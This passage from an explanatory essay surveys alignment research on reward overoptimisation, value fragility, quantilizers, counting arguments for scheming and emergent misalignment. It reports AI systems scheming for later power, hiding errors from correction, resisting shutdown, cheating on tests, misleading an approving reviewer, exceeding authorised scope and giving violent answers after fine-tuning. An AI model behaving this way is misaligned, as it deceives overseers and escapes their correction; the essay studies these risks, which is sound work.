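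Part of the explanation may be how common very large errors are. Suppose each option's reward is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winning option's lead over the average reward then comes from its true value. The option with the highest reward out of a million has a true value about 3.4 standard deviations above average, and a larger search would do better still.

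Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The largest of a million errors will typically be around 1,000, while the highest true value among the options is only about 5. The winning option almost certainly wins because of its error, and its expected true value is barely above average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results about training language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving far from the original model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but achieve no more true utility than the original model.

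When tails are heavy, a small change in probabilities can greatly change the average reward. With the 1/*x*² tail, an error above a million has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Raising that chance to one in ten thousand would add at least 100 to the average reward, but the divergence from the original distribution would be only about 0.0025 bits, so a penalty on divergence would barely increase.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which is reassuring about those models. But heavy tails are common in the real world, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward could have them.

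### Experiments with reward models

It is hard to tell when a proxy diverges from true value if nobody can measure true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

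The gold reward rose at first, roughly as the square root of the divergence from the original language model. Past a certain point it levelled off or fell, even though optimisation was still pushing the proxy reward up. Gao and colleagues noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had found very similar curves in toy environments.

One formula for such a curve is

gold reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. The curve peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1. It is back at its starting level when *d* is *e* (about 2.7) times as large as at the peak, which means a divergence about 7.4 times as large. Beyond that, the language model does worse by the gold standard than it did before any optimisation.

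Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fitted results from these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Models learned to exploit response length, and smaller models did so more. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

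Researchers had not established how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of selection.

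This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula accounted for 99% of the variation, while one proportional to the number of comparisons accounted for 57%. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy but worse for the larger ones. The pattern also held when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

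On the simplest reading of the formula, 500 times as much feedback raises the peak by only about 40%. Doubling the peak would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion. More feedback therefore helps, but making strong optimisation safe this way soon requires a very large number of comparisons.

The theoretical part of the paper also suggests why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, which just stops rising. So when the gold reward does fall, the trained proxy must be scoring some responses higher than its data justify.

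These experiments support premise 4 only at a low level of optimisation. Keeping the best of 8,192 responses scores less than 14 bits on average, and optimising too far produces a poor answer to a question. The gold models are also stand-ins for people, with flaws of their own.

The evidence for much stronger optimisation is theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To specify a safe one, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information about their preferences.

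Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. If an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, the robot will fall over. A superintelligent robot that tried to maximise the output of an untrained network would do everything it could to bring about whatever the network happened to score highly, and the result might look nothing like the present world.

But Marklund and colleagues consider settings where nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing and the present is worth much more. This is close to premise 3, so their result won't persuade someone who doubts that good futures are rare. It does support the step from that premise to the claim that a capable agent needs a very well-specified goal.

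### The dispute over fragility

Yudkowsky has claimed that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. In its general form, value fragility is the claim that whenever two agents have slightly different values and one optimises the future very hard for its own, the other will find the result nearly worthless.

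The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any difference in values, so Carlsmith applies it to people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs. Yet with complete control of the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could have slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Carlsmith also extends the argument to a single person, whose values may change a little after reading a book. By this reasoning, they should not trust their later self with the future.

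He borrows an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a stretch of track, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes until the lines divide. People with different moral views likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and that giving to charity is good, but their views lead to very different places when followed to extremes.

One reply is that people would come to share values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that people's selfish wants are easy to satisfy, which would leave most resources for aims they share. Carlsmith answers that if this helps with people, developers could perhaps give AI systems easily satisfied wants too.

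This last suggestion shows that fragility depends on the type of goal as well as on how different two goals are. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will leave nearly everything else alone, provided it doesn't go to extremes to make sure it has one. An agent that gives a little weight to other agents' values may also leave them much better off than that small weight suggests. If it leaves them 1% of all resources, they will get 10% of the value they could have had if value rises with the square root of resources, but only 1% if value rises in proportion to resources.

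Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. Her objection is stronger for goals that a system learns than for goals that someone writes down. A person who describes a face from memory may forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs of faces makes smaller errors, and most of the faces it generates have nostrils. A learned picture of human values might be imperfect in the same harmless way.

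Someone who thinks human values are fragile can answer that generating a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as it can, they often get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. People also have no reliable way to check that a network's concept of something like well-being matches theirs in situations that are new to both.

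If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can correct a slightly wrong goal as its errors appear, much as laws and social pressure now restrain companies whose aims differ from the public's. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence. One objection is that laws and social pressure work partly because no company is more powerful than everyone else combined, so a system that hid its errors until it had that much power would escape correction.

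In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Hanson objected to this whole line of argument. By his summary, they argue that training a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances, and that minds with anything valuable in them are rare, so future AI systems will probably contain little of value. He thinks this proves too much, because it applies equally to human descendants whose values change through selection or culture.

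Some people told him that AI systems might change faster than human descendants, or that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. He replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people can influence AI systems only at the start.

A commenter responded with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but competent engineers can still improve an engine's design, even though random changes will ruin it. In the same way, beings who value fun can choose to create others who value it.

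The analogy responds to the claim that all change must destroy value, but it doesn't settle which kind of change AI training is. Developers don't alter their models at random, yet they have no blueprint showing what goals a model will have. Cultural change is also a mixed case. Nobody designed most of the changes in values over the past thousand years, and few people think those changes removed everything worthwhile, although human biology hardly changed in that time.

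### Optimising less hard

Neth presents the trouble with proxies as a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function that covers everything people value is too complicated to write down and use, but one narrow enough to write down will leave things out. Neth thinks this problem affects AI, cost-benefit analysis and policies that aim only at economic growth. An AI system could kill everyone while obeying every axiom of rational choice, so making it consistent doesn't solve the problem.

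Neth's results are about the long run, so optimising a proxy can do a lot of good before then. The practical problem is stopping in time. As one solution, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the robot from changing anything its proxy omits. In the four-goods example, the robot would then stop once it had used up the idle units, with the product at 87% of its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider revising the proxy as the world changes. Once there are 28.3 units of each measured good and 15 of the fourth, people could give the robot a new proxy that includes the fourth. They show that the world will reach its best feasible state if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. But as Neth objects, people would have to be able to measure every attribute. If they could, they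 would have little need for a proxy.

Neth more modestly suggests "chill optimization", in which people let a system pursue the best proxy they have, stop it if things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether life is getting better or worse, but that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. The approach also requires the system to let them switch it off.

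Another approach is to limit how hard the agent searches. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the distribution of plans people would come up with for the task. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top 1%, weighted by the base probabilities.

No plan can then be more than a hundred times as probable as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm that the proxy doesn't count is at most a hundred times what it would be without any selection. Suppose one plan in a million would be catastrophic. A maximiser might pick such a plan every time, but the quantilizer would pick one at most once in ten thousand times, even if every catastrophic plan scores highly on the proxy.

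Softer optimisation also makes a wider range of goals acceptable. A maximiser needs a proxy that is accurate for the single highest-scoring plan, where errors are likely to be largest. A quantilizer can use a proxy that is inaccurate for the most extreme plans, as long as it is accurate for most of the top 1%. Marklund and colleagues reach a compatible result for objectives that score only outcomes. Under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

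Picking a plan at random from the top 1%, instead of taking the best one, lowers performance. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, a plan from the top 1% scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of a million plans scores about 4.9 above it. Picking from the top 0.01% raises the average to about 4.0, but the hidden harm can then be ten thousand times the base level. Small risks also add up over many decisions. An agent with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each time has a 63% chance of causing at least one in ten thousand independent decisions.

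The hundredfold limit applies to good plans as well. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% would find it at most once in ten billion. To find it reliably, the agent would have to make some plans about a trillion times as likely as they are when people choose, which takes around 40 bits of selection. The limit on hidden harm would then also rise to about a trillion times the base level, too high to give useful protection.

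## How likely a trained system is to miss the target

Premise 5 is that developers will probably fail to give an advanced AI a goal whose preferred outcomes they would endorse. This doesn't follow from the rarity of good futures, because hitting a small target is improbable only if nothing selects for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. Selection can also happen without intent, as when wings evolved more than once even though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings.

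The essay is about whether people will aim at a near-best future. MacAskill had expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of the value it could. The essay's arguments about how people might converge on good aims, or compromise where they disagree, led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%, although he still thought the target was small.

Selection can overcome long odds quickly if its tests distinguish good systems from bad ones. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to have any of 2²⁰ goals, only one of which is good, and developers reject any system that fails a test. A system with the good goal always passes, and each test catches half of the remaining systems with bad goals. If a system has passed twenty tests, the odds that its goal is good are about even. After thirty tests, they are about a thousand to one in favour.

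Now suppose that one bad goal in 1,024 makes a system behave well in every test. About 1,024 bad goals then remain no matter how many tests the developers run, and the chance that a system that passes has the good goal never rises above about one in a thousand. The outcome therefore depends on whether training and testing can separate the good goal from bad ones that produce the same behaviour, and on whether those bad goals were as likely as the good one to begin with.

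### The counting argument

The most common argument for premise 5 counts goals. In the general form that *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes, we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. For a trained system, the steps are:

1. Many different goals would make a system behave well in training.
2. Few of them would also lead to outcomes that people endorse once the system meets new situations or gains more power.
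3. Training does not favour those few strongly enough to make up for their small number.
4. So a trained system probably has one of the others.

The first two steps are fairly easy to accept, and most of the dispute is about the third.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines a version of this argument about "schemers", systems that perform well in training because they expect this to give them, or other AI systems, more power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each episode of training. To earn a high reward without scheming, the system has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over the rest of time. Any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now, if scheming is a good strategy. So more goals could produce a successful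 schemer than a successful non-schemer.

The "strict" argument concludes directly from this that training will probably produce a schemer, but Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version. The strict argument could fail because training might favour one class of systems over another. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant for dinner, even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The hazy version is that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

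### Why networks don't just memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. A network that overfits gives the right answers to its training problems but fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can give any answers at all to the new problems.

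In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions agree with all the examples. The share of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If training chose among them at random, the network would almost never learn to add, but it did.

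Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way, and they were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training started from no better position and ended close to many of these networks, but the network it found scored 98.5%.

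Belrose and Pope blame the "principle of indifference", which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as with the count of good futures. They conclude that we have very little reason to expect scheming, and put the chance that it will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Some commenters on their essay replied that the addition example should count a network's internal settings rather than functions, because training searches over settings and many settings can produce the same function. For a simple analogy, consider computer programs that are 100 bits long. If adding correctly takes 30 particular bits, the other 70 are free, so 2⁷⁰ programs add correctly. If memorising the examples takes 60 particular bits, the other 40 determine the program's answers to everything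 else, so only 2⁴⁰ programs memorise the examples. The programs that add are about a billion times as common, even though they all compute the same function and the memorising programs compute many different ones.

Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise. This makes counting a usable method again, but the argument about goals now depends on which goals are simplest to specify. One commenter suggested that a system could take its goal from whatever random bits were in its memory. Such a system would be simpler to specify than one with the goal of being helpful, and nearly every goal it could get this way would be bad. Another doubted that counting still contributed anything to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value of its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6.

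Simplicity may not favour bad goals by much, either. Carlsmith estimates how much of a network's capacity a concept such as honesty takes up. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a millionth of the total on average. A capable system would need most of these concepts anyway to understand the world, so pursuing honesty could take very little capacity beyond what the system already uses to represent it.

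Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes, the system learned to go for the coin. Many strange goals would still have fitted these episodes, but training did not produce one of them.

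### What training selects for

Success on new problems shows that a network's behaviour generalises, but a schemer would also succeed on them. The coin-collecting system was far too simple to scheme, so it can't show whether training would prevent scheming in a system capable of it.

In Carlsmith's account, training adjusts a system according to the consequences of its actions over a limited period, which he calls the episode. Suppose a system is rewarded for collecting coins but cares about the number of paperclips in the next century. Training will penalise it if it neglects the coins, but will have nothing to correct if it collects them in order to make paperclips later. Developers can search for situations in which a system would give up reward now for a long-term benefit and train against that behaviour, though this may work less well once the system understands that it is in training.

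But scheming may not protect the schemer's goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering their brain to make them stack better. They might end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring different charities. Grace argues that once a system is scheming, any other long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, so its goal could drift without affecting its reward. A system that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

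Belrose and Pope think a trained system learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and they reject the assumption that it also contains a separate goal. Their view of goals is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how natural selection could produce frogs that aim at flies and not at small black dots, when both aims get the frog the same meals. Belrose and Pope answer that selection doesn't need to, as long as frogs behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

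This seems right for frogs in their usual surroundings, but premise 5 is largely about what systems will do in situations unlike their training.

In another example from Belrose and Pope, a hospital's planning system generates many plans and picks the one that a network trained on past cases scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that a wider search would find plans that confuse the network, not plots to blackmail the management. One such plan might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This weakens the case for scheming, but it doesn't make the system aligned, since a hospital that never operates is the sort of result we should expect from strongly optimising a proxy.

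Neither the counting argument for schemers nor the criticism of it yields a probability. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to expect schemers, but doesn't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%. To support that figure, Belrose and Pope rely on brief claims about what networks learn easily. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. But such a sign might be obvious to a system that already understands its situation in detail.

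### The case for strange goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't choose the goals of the systems they train. According to the book's online resources, an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things.

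Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks their argument into three premises. The first is that current methods produce systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The second is that the world such a system most wants has almost no value by human standards. The third is that a superintelligent system could take over and get what it most wants.

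Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, doubts the first premise but doesn't dismiss it. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it. Language models, by contrast, first learn from a huge amount of human writing, and probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness long before developers try to instill them. A system can understand a concept without caring about it, but a concept it already has is more likely to shape what it wants.

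Carlsmith also thinks that people who worry about alignment treat the evidence unevenly. If they count a chatbot that threatens its users as evidence, they should also count all the chatbots that don't. Current models often behave well in situations somewhat different from their training. When they have deceived people or resisted being shut down, their reasons have mostly been recognisable, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. Carlsmith had not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue for a long-term goal that looked truly alien. Still, he finds some models' recorded reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look strange if we understood them better.

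His larger disagreement is about how much strangeness matters. He accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, but argues that developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than systems people would trust to run the universe. An image classifier can make some errors no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a strange system might refuse every dangerous option it actually encounters, though for different reasons than a person would.

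A goal or habit only has to produce safe behaviour in the situations that arise, which makes the target larger. But some of those situations will be new, and if one of them is a real chance to take over, the system has to behave safely the first time. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange systems smarter than humans to turn down power.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a more hostile review, complains that the book relies on analogies and presents no theory that data could refute. The complaint is partly fair when applied to claims about superintelligent systems, since nobody can test those claims yet. But the claim that training for one thing can produce something quite different also applies to existing models, and researchers have tested it there.

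### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

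The controls suggest that the model learned more than a coding habit. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the misalignment did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the same kind of insecure code was presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and also found it after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

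*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier findings that when a model is trained to write insecure code, a broad change to the model is more stable and fits the training examples better than a narrow change that affects only how it writes code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for models that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples.

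These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute about counting. The models did not acquire goals at random from a huge list. Their answers resembled those of a human villain, which suggests that what they had learned from human writing shaped the outcome. But Belrose and Pope find it reassuring that networks generalise, and here the models generalised bad behaviour to situations where nobody had taught it.

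The size and reliability of the effect remain unclear. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences and asked them eight of the standard questions. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological preferences. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on insecure code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or the standard test partly measures something other than misalignment.

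*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect depended on response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets each and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

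shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a model that went from misbehaving 50% of the time to 75% would have a shift of 0.5. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no shift.

The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, and had no clear relation to model size. The two newest models shifted least, but this isn't strong evidence that newer models are safer, because the fine-tuning method changed a smaller part of Qwen3.8 than of the other models. The second-newest, Gemma 4 31B, had an average shift of 0.08, but its shift in deception was 0.43. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect incompetence instead of a change in motive.

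Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, so reward hacking is a more realistic route to emergent misalignment. According to Domingues and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues induced it that way in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, using the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products. If exploiting a faulty test can change how a model behaves elsewhere, developers could cause misalignment without choosing any harmful examples. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests that developers have not eliminated such faults or models' habit of exploiting them.

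All these experiments measure behaviour, mostly answers to questions. In a chat, a model may recommend wiping out humanity without having a lasting goal of doing so. The results show that developers can miss the target in ways they did not foresee, but they don't show how often a much stronger system would end up with a dangerous goal after careful training.

### Correcting failures that people can measure

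In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and power seeking. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods, training a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and comparing results.

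Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one each method closed on several tests. A method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so the agents couldn't score well by improving on only one test. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another gives 60%, but closing 90% on one and nothing on the other gives zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

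For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of roughly 150, some of which will have scored well by luck.

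In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65% on the audit, using only about 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72%.

These results are the closest parallel to aircraft design. When people can recognise and measure a failure, they can successfully select against it, and other AI systems can do much of that work. This is good evidence that training can move a model's behaviour towards a chosen target. However, Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to failures that have good tests. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that some failures might appear only during work that lasts for days.

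The automated researchers were not perfectly aligned either. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

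In September 2026, Anthropic gave its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, a "low" risk rating in its system card, which reports how the company tested the model. The same month, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters.

A low rating can reflect limited abilities and good safeguards as well as good goals, so it doesn't establish what goals Opus 5.5 has. A model that exceeds its authority may be going too far in pursuing its assigned task, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI did catch the problem before release, but with a much stronger system, developers would need to catch such problems even if the system could recognise their tests and had a reason to pass them.
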